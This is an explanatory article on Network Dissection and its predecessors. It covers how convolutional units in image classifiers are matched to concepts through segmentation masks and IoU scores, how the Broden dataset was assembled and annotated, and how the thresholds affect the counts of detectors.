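# Network Dissection and its successors: matching convolutional units to concepts with segmentation masks

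## Convolutional units and how they were labelled before 2017

Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is an interpretability method for naming what the individual units of an image-recognition network respond to. It compares the regions of an image where each unit is active with the regions that people have marked as lamps, wheels, grass and about a thousand other things. A unit whose active regions match the marked lamps well enough gets the label "lamp", along with a score for the match. Before this method, researchers mostly looked at the images that activated a unit most and wrote down what those images had in common.

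### What a unit computes

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a prediction, such as "kitchen" or "bicycle", through a series of layers. The image enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the basic operation, in which a small block of weights called a kernel slides across the input. At each stop, the layer multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. On a colour image, a kernel three positions high and three wide has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, so each stop reduces 27 numbers to one. Most networks of the period then replace negative results with zero. The numbers from all the stops form a new grid called the activation map.

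A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, consisting of one kernel and the activation map it produces. Researchers also call it a filter or a neuron. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image classification contest in 2012, has 384 units, and the fourth layer takes all 384 maps as input. Training sets the weights, and no one specifies in advance which pattern a unit should respond to. The same kernel is applied at every position, so a unit responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears, and the location of a high value in the map shows roughly where the pattern is in the image.

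Only roughly, because the maps shrink as the network gets deeper. Dumoulin and Visin give the length of one side of a map as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where i is the side of the input, k the side of the kernel, p the width of a border of zeros around the input, and s the stride, meaning how far the kernel moves between stops. The brackets mean rounding down. Pooling layers, which keep only a summary such as the largest value from each small window, follow the same rule without the border.

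VGG-16, for example, is a 2014 network with 13 convolutional layers. Its 3 × 3 kernels move one position at a time over an input padded with a one-pixel border of zeros, so a convolution doesn't change the size: 224 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 224. Its pooling layers use 2 × 2 windows and a stride of 2, so each one halves the side. Four of them reduce it from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. A unit in the last convolutional layers therefore produces 14 × 14 = 196 values for an image of 50,176 pixels, or one value for every block of 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to show the outline of a cat's ear.

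### Receptive fields

Each value in a map depends on more than its own 16 × 16 block. The region of the image that can affect it is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the side of this region for a network whose layers follow one another in a single chain:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

The receptive field starts at one pixel, and each layer widens it by the layer's kernel size minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 kernels and a stride of 4, and is followed by a pooling layer with 3 × 3 windows. The receptive field after these two layers is 1 + 10 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. At the last pooling layer it is 195 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels across.

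The theoretical figure overstates the region that matters. If it didn't, a deep unit would be nearly useless for locating anything. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the real extent in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They took the images that activated a unit most, covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels at about 5,000 different positions in each image, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then centred the results on the point of strongest activation and averaged them to get an empirical receptive field. The table shows their averages for an AlexNet-style network that classifies scenes.

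| Layer | Units | Activation map | Theoretical receptive field (pixels per side) | Measured receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

In the last row the measured field covers about a seventh of the theoretical area. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain the gap in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A pixel at the centre of the field has many paths through the layers to the output, while a pixel at the edge has very few. For simplified networks they prove that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian (bell) curve. The width of that curve grows with the square root of the number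 of layers, but the theoretical field grows in direct proportion to the number of layers, so the share of the field that has any real effect shrinks as the network gets deeper. Because influence is concentrated near the centre, it is reasonable to treat a high value in a coarse map as evidence about a particular place in the image.

### Masks and their overlap

Comparing a unit with a concept also requires a record of where the concept appears in an image. A segmentation mask is the set of pixels in an image that carry a given label, such as all the pixels that belong to a dog. It is more exact than a bounding box, which is a rectangle drawn around an object and usually includes some background.

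Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well two masks agree. It is the number of pixels that lie in both masks divided by the number that lie in at least one:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one mask has 10 pixels, the other has 20, and they share 5. Together they cover 10 + 20 − 5 = 25 pixels, so the IoU is 5/25 = 0.2. The IoU ranges from 0 for masks that do not overlap to 1 for identical masks. Two masks of equal size that overlap by half score only a third, and a mask of 10 pixels that lies wholly inside one of 250 scores only 0.04. A unit that responds only to the eyes of a dog will therefore score poorly against masks of whole dogs, however reliable it is. Some papers call IoU the Jaccard index.

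### Reading a unit from its strongest images

Researchers had been naming units for several years without any such measure. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, ran about 10 million image regions through a network, sorted them by the activation of one unit, and displayed the top 16. Some units responded to people or text, and one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the top nine activations of each unit and added a technique for projecting an activation back onto the pixels that caused it. They illustrated its value with a unit whose nine image patches appeared to have little in common, where the projections picked out the grass in the background rather than the objects in front.

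Zhou and colleagues used a survey to compare the units of two networks with the same design, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of objects and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, each showing only the active region. Each worker named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Three images that did not activate the unit were used to check that workers were paying attention. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent.

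The paper's title refers to its result for the scene network, which was trained without object labels. In the network's last pooling layer, 15 units nevertheless responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each of the six responding to a different type of lamp. Another 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects. The detected objects were mostly those that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for classifying a scene, and at 0.54 with how common it was. Zhou and colleagues also checked some of their labels against hand-drawn object masks from the SUN database, a collection of annotated scenes, and reported Jaccard scores. Their work already had most of what Network Dissection needed, but they used the masks only after people had chosen the names, and someone had to match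 each worker's wording to a SUN category by hand.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, raised what seems to be the basic objection to naming a unit after the images that activate it most strongly. If a unit's top ten images are all cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. A true cat detector would fire on nearly all cats and on little else. One can test for this by ranking all the images by activation and measuring how many cats the unit finds and how many of its responses are false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues did this for 20 object classes and found such units for only a few, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, a classifier needed 30 to 40 of the layer's units to reach 90 per cent of its full performance.

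Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, presented both kinds of evidence for parts of objects such as wheels, heads and legs. Their first test used no human judgement of the units. They treated each peak in a unit's activation map as a detection of a certain part, adjusted the position and size of its box with a fitted correction, and counted the detection as correct if the box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the real part. They also used a search algorithm to pick the best combination of units for each part. With the correction and the search, 34 of 105 parts met their fairly generous standard for detection. The number rose to 71 when they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances, which shows that the units often fired on a part but also fired in many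 other places.

In the second test, two annotators examined all 4,096 pairings of 256 units with 16 object classes and judged whether each unit's ten strongest activations on the class systematically covered the same thing. Seven of the ten images were enough to count as a match. On average, 7 per cent of the units matched a part of the object, 3 per cent a background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent something else, often a colour or texture. Most matched nothing that the annotators could name. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so any single name for it would have been wrong for two of these three classes.

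Even so, the human test was more lenient than the detection test. Under the human test, 59 of the annotated parts had a matching unit, compared with 34 under the detection test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the ten images, which leave out all weaker responses and false alarms. They suggest that earlier claims about part detectors were too strong for the same reason. This looks right, and it applies equally to claims about the object detectors in the scene network, except where masks supported the names.

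### Cost, and the lack of a common scale

Labelling by hand was slow. AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional units and VGG-16 has 4,224. Showing one worker 60 images for each unit of VGG-16 takes more than 250,000 images, and the work must be repeated for every new network, or for the same network at a later stage of training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, state that human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, some versions of which have more than a hundred layers.

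The answers also had no common scale, which more labour would not have fixed. About 60 per cent of units had a clear theme in the survey of the scene and object networks, and about 20 per cent did in the study of parts. These figures can't be used to compare how interpretable the networks were, because the studies used different annotators, cut-offs and images. The survey drew 60 images from a large mixed collection and accepted any theme, while the study of parts drew ten images from one object class at a time. Free wording made comparison harder still. When three raters described the same unit in different phrases, Zhou, Bau and their co-authors had to choose the most common phrase or, if there was none, the most confident rater's phrase. These methods therefore gave no figure for comparing layers, network designs or ways of training.

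### The claim about random directions

There was also reason to doubt that single units were the right thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the usual procedure and wrote it as a formula. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a layer produces for an image x. Looking for the images that most excite unit i means looking for the x that maximises

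⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The product is just the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues then replaced eᵢ with a list v of random numbers, so that the product became a random mixture of all the units in the layer, and collected the images that maximised that instead.

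The images for the mixtures appeared to belong together just as well as those for the units. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left, and those for another were digits with a round stroke at the top. Photographs in AlexNet gave the same result. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that individual units have no special place in it. If that is correct, a label such as "lamp unit" describes an arbitrary choice of axis, and a list of labelled units shows little about how the network has organised what it learned.

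However, the evidence consisted only of rows of top-ranked images and the judgement that each row shared a theme, so it had the weakness that Agrawal and colleagues identified a year later. People are good at finding something in common among ten pictures, and a comparison by eye could easily miss a large difference between units and mixtures. Szegedy and colleagues noted that such an analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs. Settling the question would require scoring units and mixtures in the same way, over many images, against concepts fixed beforehand. Bau and colleagues took the 2013 claim as their default hypothesis and tested it by rotating the axes of a layer and counting how many concepts still had a matching unit.

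## The Broden dataset and the annotation it required

To score units against concepts chosen beforehand, researchers need a large set of images with those concepts already marked. The marks must show exactly which pixels each concept covers in each image, including when it covers none. A missing mark does as much harm as a wrong one, because if nobody outlined a lamp in a photograph, the method counts a lamp unit's correct response to it as a false positive.

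Bau and colleagues assembled Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) for Network Dissection by combining five existing datasets, none of which covered everything from colours to whole scenes. They added colour names by computer and did not outline anything themselves. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) reports that Broden has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, which makes more than 70 million image-concept pairs.

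### The five sources

The three largest categories in Broden all draw on ADE20K. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes it as about 25,000 photographs of everyday places with outlines of objects, their parts, and sometimes parts of those parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part add labels to photographs from the Pascal VOC 2010 image recognition contest. Pascal-Context labels the whole image, including the background, and Pascal-Part labels the parts of 20 object classes. OpenSurfaces supplies materials such as fabric and paper, and the Describable Textures Dataset textures such as "chequered".

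| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Generated by computer | 59,250 |

The concept counts in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the 1,197 that Zhou and colleagues state in their longer account of Network Dissection, probably because the table counts some words in more than one category. Fong and Vedaldi found pixel masks for 682 concepts. That leaves 515 of the 1,197, which matches the table's 468 scenes and 47 textures, so the surplus must be in the other four categories, whose counts add up to 861.

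The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released is consistent with this explanation. It gives every label a "primary" category, the one in which the label has the greatest coverage. This step would be unnecessary if each label had only one category. "Door" plausibly has more than one, since a door in ADE20K can be an object or a part of a cabinet.

### From labels to concepts

The source datasets had different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues reduced every label to an English word and merged labels that shared a synonym. The code merges "aeroplane" with "airplane", for example, and "shrub" with "bush". According to a comment in the code, its author went through candidate pairs from ADE20K by hand and kept those where one word could replace the other without changing the meaning. At least one entry, meant to turn "windowpane" into "window", is misspelled "windopane"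 and so never matches the correct word.

Merging by synonym can also combine different concepts. The synonym lists included "machine" as another name for a car, "can" for a toilet and "wheel" for a bicycle. Keeping the last of these would have grouped outlines of whole bicycles with outlines of wheels. Bau and colleagues excluded 29 such over-general synonyms. They excluded only the pairings, so "wheel" remains a separate concept.

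Network Dissection also dropped position words such as "left" and "top" from labels, so "left arm" and "right arm" both became "arm". The code also removes "person" from "person arm". Labels with fewer than ten images were left out.

Unlike most segmentation datasets, Broden allows several labels on one pixel. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black", so it belongs to the masks of all three concepts. This drops the detail that the leg is the left front one. The "leg" label is also no longer specific to cats, because it covers legs from every source. ADE20K uses the same word for a part of a chair, so the concept probably includes furniture. A unit that responded to animal legs but not chair legs would then score lower for "leg" than it would if the concept covered only animals.

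### Labels that nobody outlined

Code assigned the colour labels, without human annotators. For each pixel, it divides the red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by eight and rounds down. This places the pixel in one of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 cells, so a pixel with the values 200, 30 and 40 goes to cell (25, 3, 5). A table then gives the most probable colour name for each cell. The probabilities come from 2009 work by Joost van de Weijer and colleagues, which used colour names found on Google Images. The eleven names are black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. The lookup does not use the surrounding pixels, so a shadowed part of a white wall can be labelled grey.

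Scenes and textures have labels for whole images only, so a photograph of a kitchen is labelled "kitchen" on every pixel, and a photograph of a striped shirt would be labelled "striped" on the background too. Suppose a unit fires on the stove in every kitchen photograph, covering a fifth of each image, and never fires anywhere else. It identifies kitchens perfectly, but its IoU with "kitchen" is only 0.2. For these 515 concepts, 43 per cent of the list, the score can show that a unit fires in the right images but gives little evidence of whether it fires in the right place. Fong and Vedaldi left these concepts out of their segmentation tests.

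### One annotator in a clothing shop

A single expert annotator drew the outlines in ADE20K. Zhou and colleagues used one annotator because reliable annotators are hard to find, and because people who choose their own labels tend to name the same thing differently. The annotator was almost certainly Adela Barriuso, a co-author of the paper. *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) describes how she labelled the SUN database, one of the sources of ADE20K's images.

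Barriuso owned a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca, had no training in computer vision, and labelled images when there were no customers. Between 2006 and 2012 she outlined more than 250,000 objects, or roughly 40,000 a year. ADE20K has 25,210 images, which at an average of 29 outlines per image would have about 730,000 outlines in total.

The annotator drew each outline by clicking on the corners of an object, which takes four clicks for a window and many more for a tree. In a room, she usually began with the ceiling and walls, went on to the furniture, and finished with the floor. One crowded image needed more than 100 labels, and she found it almost impossible to label two such images in a row.

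Naming objects was often harder than outlining them. English was not Barriuso's first language, and she kept notebooks of words arranged by topic to keep her labels consistent. When she found that "screen" could translate several Spanish words, she settled on "folding screen", "shower screen" and "movie screen".

She also made rules of her own. She never labelled reflections in a mirror or anything behind glass, including closed windows, so a cake in a transparent container became a "container". She labelled flowers in a pot as a "plant" and cut flowers in a jar as "flowers". She tended to skip pictures full of things she could not name, such as laboratories. If she kept to these rules in ADE20K, they affect the scores of units. For example, a unit that correctly detects a cake under glass would be scored as wrong there because the mask labels the cake as a container.

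The outlines then had to be converted into masks. Outlines in Barriuso's successor dataset include the hidden portions of objects, so they often overlap, and a program has to work out which object is in front. Zhou and colleagues put background such as sky and walls at the back. If one outline lies wholly inside another, the inner object goes in front. If two outlines overlap only partly, the object with more of its corner points in the shared area goes in front. This is a sensible guess, but it can be wrong.

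### How consistent the labels are

Zhou and colleagues asked their annotator to label 61 randomly chosen images again after six months. On average, 82.4 per cent of the pixels received the same label both times. The remaining 17.6 per cent differed because she drew a boundary in a different place (5.7 per cent), chose a different name (6.0), or outlined an object on only one of the two occasions (5.9).

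The medians are different, at 4.8 per cent for boundaries, 0.3 for names and 2.6 for missing objects. A few images therefore account for most of the naming errors. In one of them, the annotator called the same large region "snow" one time and "ground" the other.

Two outside annotators with experience of labelling images did much worse when they labelled 20 of the images. Their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5 and 75 per cent of the pixels. For the better of the two, missing objects accounted for 35.8 percentage points of the difference, different names for 14.9, and different boundaries for only 7.9. The outside annotators drew an average of 16 outlines per image, while the expert drew 29. Two people and 20 images are a small sample, but the results suggest that finding every object and naming it consistently take much more care than tracing it.

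The 82.4 per cent figure measures how consistently one annotator labelled the same images twice, not whether her labels were correct. A rule she applied both times, such as ignoring things behind glass, would not lower it. The figure is also a share of all pixels, so it mostly reflects large surfaces such as walls and sky. Agreement on lamps or door handles could be much lower.

Even so, boundary errors of this size probably matter little to Network Dissection. Two masks of equal size that share 82.4 per cent of their pixels have an IoU of 0.70, and the method accepts a unit as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04. Unlabelled objects are a more serious problem, because correct responses to them are counted as errors.

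### Uneven coverage

Each colour appears in an average of 59,250 images, and each scene in an average of 38. The colour figure is high partly because the code sets no minimum area, so a single pink pixel is enough to count an image under "pink". Because there are so few images per scene, a handful of unusual photographs can change a scene's score.

Coverage is also uneven within a category. Zhou and colleagues found that the object counts in ADE20K roughly follow Zipf's law, with a few very common classes and many rare ones. Sky, wall, building and floor are so common that a fixed layout of these four, applied to every image, labels 20.9 per cent of the pixels correctly. Yet the annotator was still finding a new class of object about once every 300 outlines. ADE20K has 2,693 classes of objects and background, but Broden has only 584 object concepts even with Pascal-Context added. Some of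 the loss is due to merging, and most of it is probably due to the ten-image minimum. The average of 491 images per object is therefore a poor guide to the typical object, which may have only a few dozen.

The part labels are also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues report that the annotator marked parts exhaustively in ADE20K's 2,000 validation images but not in its 20,210 training images, so a training image may have outlines for a car's door handles but not for its wheels.

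Joining the datasets created more gaps, because each source had labels for only some categories. A wooden table in an ADE20K photograph is labeled "table" but has no material label, since those come from OpenSurfaces. Bau and colleagues therefore scored each concept only on images with at least one label from its category, so the score for "wood" ignores photographs without material labels. This rule doesn't help with the unmarked wheels, because that photograph has labeled door handles and is therefore included when scoring any part.

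It also makes the evidence for different categories hard to compare. The 47 textures average 140 images each, so a texture score uses at most about 6,600 images, roughly a tenth of Broden, while a colour score uses nearly all of it.

To add a concept by hand, annotators would have to outline it wherever it appears and check that it is absent everywhere else, which is the work that the outside annotators did worst. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score poorly, however clear the concept is to people. Later researchers tried several ways of extending Broden's list of concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020) replaced the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation network, which can label new images but must still learn its concepts from examples that people have marked.

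## The 2017 procedure, step by step

Network Dissection measures how well each unit outlines a given concept in Broden's images, as if the unit were a segmentation model for that concept alone. Bau and colleagues repeat the test for every pairing of a unit with one of the 1,197 concepts, which comes to about 306,000 pairings for the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

The method only runs images forward through the network and does not train it further. Bau and colleagues give a running time of about 40 minutes for that AlexNet layer in the instructions released with their code.

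### From activation maps to masks

The procedure first runs every Broden image through the network and stores each unit's activation map. Each map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so 60,000 images give about 10 million values per unit.

Each unit then gets its own threshold T, the value that its activation a exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images:

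P(a > T) = 0.005

For the AlexNet layer, each unit's threshold keeps roughly its 50,000 highest values. Setting a separate threshold for each unit corrects for some units producing much larger values than others. The 50,000 values average less than one per image and are not spread evenly, so a unit that fires on several neighbouring positions at once has an empty mask for most Broden images.

The maps are much coarser than the concept masks, so the next step enlarges them by bilinear interpolation. A pixel between four known values gets a weighted average of the four, with nearer values counting for more. Bau and colleagues place each known value at the centre of its receptive field. In the AlexNet layer, neighbouring centres are 16 pixels apart, so the 13 centres in a row span 192 pixels of a 227-pixel-wide image. Stretching the map to the full width would instead space the values 17.5 pixels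 apart and put the outermost ones about 9 pixels too close to the edge.

The activation mask is the set of pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. The mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels only approximately, because the code sets T on the small maps and applies it to the enlarged ones. Suppose one position in a small map is above T and all its neighbours are zero. If its value is twice T, the mask covers about 0.6 of a 16 × 16 block, and if it is ten times T, about 2.7 blocks. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017) simplify this in a short workshop paper, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by describing the threshold as selecting 0.5 per cent of the pixels.

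Later versions changed these details. Fong and Vedaldi applied the threshold before enlarging the maps, and ignored the receptive-field centres to save time. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a simpler 2018 version of the code, uses a faster enlargement function, and according to its instructions, its results differ slightly from the original's. Small differences in scores between versions therefore mean little.

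Even a carefully enlarged map may be misaligned by a few pixels, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a unit may respond to something off-centre in its receptive field. This lowers the IoU more for small objects. If a unit's mask exactly matches a square object 50 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 4 pixels reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.85. For an object 10 pixels wide, the same shift reduces it to 0.43. The error probably matters little for beds and buildings, but it could make the procedure miss a good detector of door handles.

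### Scoring a unit against a concept

Let M(x) be a unit's activation mask for image x, and L(x) the set of pixels labelled with a concept. The score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where both sums run over images. The program adds up the overlaps and the unions first and divides once at the end, so the result is a single score for the dataset and not an average of scores for single images. If a unit fires in an image without the concept, the image adds to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top. The same happens if the concept is present and the unit does not fire. This meets the objection that Agrawal and colleagues had raised to naming units after their top images, because false alarms and misses both lower the score. It also gives large objects more weight, so one photograph filled by a train can count for more than a hundred with a train in the distance.

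The sums include only images that have a label from the concept's category. Only about a tenth of Broden's images have texture labels, so a unit that responded to stripes everywhere could easily have nine tenths of its mask in images without those labels. Including those images would count every correct response there as a false alarm. The code therefore counts a unit's active pixels separately for each category, using only the images labelled for that category.

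The threshold still comes from all the images, so a unit's mask may cover much more or much less than 0.5 per cent of the pixels within one category's images. If all of a unit's strongest responses fell in the texture images, its mask would cover about 5 per cent of the pixels in those images.

Finally, the unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU if that score is above 0.04, and it then counts as a detector for that concept. Many units pass the cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring one. Unit 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, has the label "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, but they note that it responds to white ellipsoids, which the label leaves out, as well as to jets.

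The procedure also chooses the best of 1,197 concepts and scores it on the same images, which makes the score slightly too high because some of the best match will be luck. This matters most for concepts with few images, such as scenes. Fong and Vedaldi, who looked for the best unit for each concept, avoided this by choosing the unit on one set of images and scoring it on another.

### A worked example

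Suppose that the images for a category have 1,000,000 pixels in total. A unit's mask covers 5,000 of them, the concept "dog" covers 20,000, and 1,500 pixels are in both. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 = 23,500 pixels, so

IoU = 1,500 / 23,500 = 0.064

The unit is a dog detector, although 70 per cent of its mask lies on something other than dogs.

IoU runs from 0 to 1, but this unit, which scored 0.064, could not have scored above 0.25. Its mask has only 5,000 pixels, so even if all of them were on dogs, the union would be the 20,000 dog pixels and the IoU would be 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25. A mask of the same size placed at random would have about 2 per cent of its pixels, or 100, on dogs, for an IoU of 100 / 24,900, or about 0.004. The cut-off of 0.04 is thus about ten times the level of chance and about a sixth of the maximum.

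If the unit's mask covers a share m of the pixels and the concept covers a share c, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. The table gives this maximum for m = 0.5 per cent, calculated from the definition of IoU rather than taken from the papers.

| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | IoU of a random mask | Part of the unit's mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
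|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | Impossible |

The same cut-off is therefore lenient for some concepts and very strict for others. A unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels even if 92 per cent of the unit's mask lies elsewhere. For a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, or less than 0.02 per cent, no unit with a mask of this size can pass. Colours are close to the upper limit because the eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so each colour covers 9 per cent on average. A unit needs about three quarters of its mask on a colour of that size to count as a detector.

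Real scores are consistent with this. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show 30 selected units from three networks, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. The highest score is for a ResNet unit matched to trains. If the unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, trains must cover between 0.15 and 1.7 per cent for it to reach 0.293, and that score may be close to the maximum possible.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown match their concepts "only to 30%", and that the cut-off is "surprisingly low" and unexplained. The first objection does not account for the maximum possible IoU, since an IoU of 0.3 can mean that nearly all of a unit's mask lies on the concept. The second is fair, because Bau and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.04, and the calculation above suggests that no single cut-off could be equally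 strict for a colour and a door handle.

### Why 0.5 per cent

To justify the activation threshold, Zhou and colleagues relabelled the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, letting each unit keep between 0.25 and 4 per cent of its activations. The method found fewer objects below 0.5 per cent, because the small masks missed some of them, and above that level it gave more units general labels such as colours, textures and large regions.

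At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, the best label for both became "brown". They conclude that the units are sensitive to brown in general and to paintings or horses in particular, and that only a tight threshold reveals the more specific sensitivity.

Part of the change, however, follows from how IoU is calculated. Suppose brown covers 10 per cent of the pixels and horses cover 0.5 per cent. If the unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent, the highest possible scores are 0.05 for brown and 1 for horse. If it covers 4 per cent, they are 0.4 for brown and 0.125 for horse. A looser threshold would favour brown even if the unit's weaker activations had no special connection with the colour.

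Mask area is probably not the whole explanation. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also found that lowering the threshold favours some categories of label over others. But the labels changed differently when the researchers started from a unit's lowest activations instead of its highest, which would not happen if only mask area mattered. They call the usual threshold arbitrary and argue that it gives a partial view of a unit, since weaker activations can carry information too.

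The 0.5 per cent threshold seems reasonable for finding what a unit responds to most strongly, and Zhou and colleagues showed that it gives more specific answers than looser thresholds. But a label such as "horse" may not describe what the unit does the rest of the time. The exact value is not essential. *dissect_all.sh*, a script from Bau's later dissection code, keeps the top 1 per cent of activations and leaves the IoU cut-off at 0.04, which makes the test easier to pass for many concepts. For a concept that covers 2 per cent of the pixels, only 12 per cent of the unit's mask has to fall on the concept, compared with 19 per cent at the 0.5 per cent threshold.

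### Does the cut-off affect the rankings?

Bau and colleagues state that a different IoU cut-off would change the number of detectors in every network but leave the order of the networks the same. They give no counts at other cut-offs to support this. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the method to networks that read chest X-rays and keeps both the 0.5 per cent activation threshold and the 0.04 IoU cut-off. It defends the cut-off in a similar way, saying that the comparison between models is what matters.

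The number of units counted as concept detectors depends on the IoU cut-off. MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, published a page of results for AlexNet's last convolutional layer titled *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The page also lists at least 20 units with an IoU of 0.03, so lowering the cut-off to 0.025 would raise the number of detectors by a fifth or more.

The claim about rankings is plausible where the gap between two networks is large, because every network is scored against the same concepts and the differences in maximum score affect all of them. But if two networks have similar counts, a few dozen units just below the cut-off could reverse their order. Comparisons between categories are even less reliable, because the cut-off is much harder to reach for a colour than for most objects. If a layer has many object detectors and few colour detectors,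 part of the difference may come from the scoring.

### Counting unique detectors

Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by counting its unique detectors, the different concepts matched by at least one unit. Ten units that match "dog" add one to this count. In the AlexNet layer above, 99 detectors cover 61 concepts. MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports nearly the same number of detectors for a third convolutional layer, but they cover far fewer concepts.

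Whether one counts detectors or concepts can change the result of a comparison. Zhou, Bau and Torralba give both counts for objects in the last convolutional layers of four networks, two trained on photographs of objects (ImageNet) and two on photographs of scenes (Places). The last column of the table shows their figures divided by the size of the layer.

| Network | Training images | Units | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Unique object detectors per 100 units |
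|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |

The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object detectors than the one trained on Places, but it detects fewer kinds of object. Both ResNets have more unique detectors than either AlexNet, but they have eight times as many units. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the number of unique detectors of all kinds by the number of units, VGG came first instead of ResNet. They kept the undivided count as their main measure because it better reflects the range of concepts in a layer.

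Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers that normally follow it. They found many more unique detectors, while the network's accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Because they made both changes, width may not account for the whole increase in detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, brought no significant gain.

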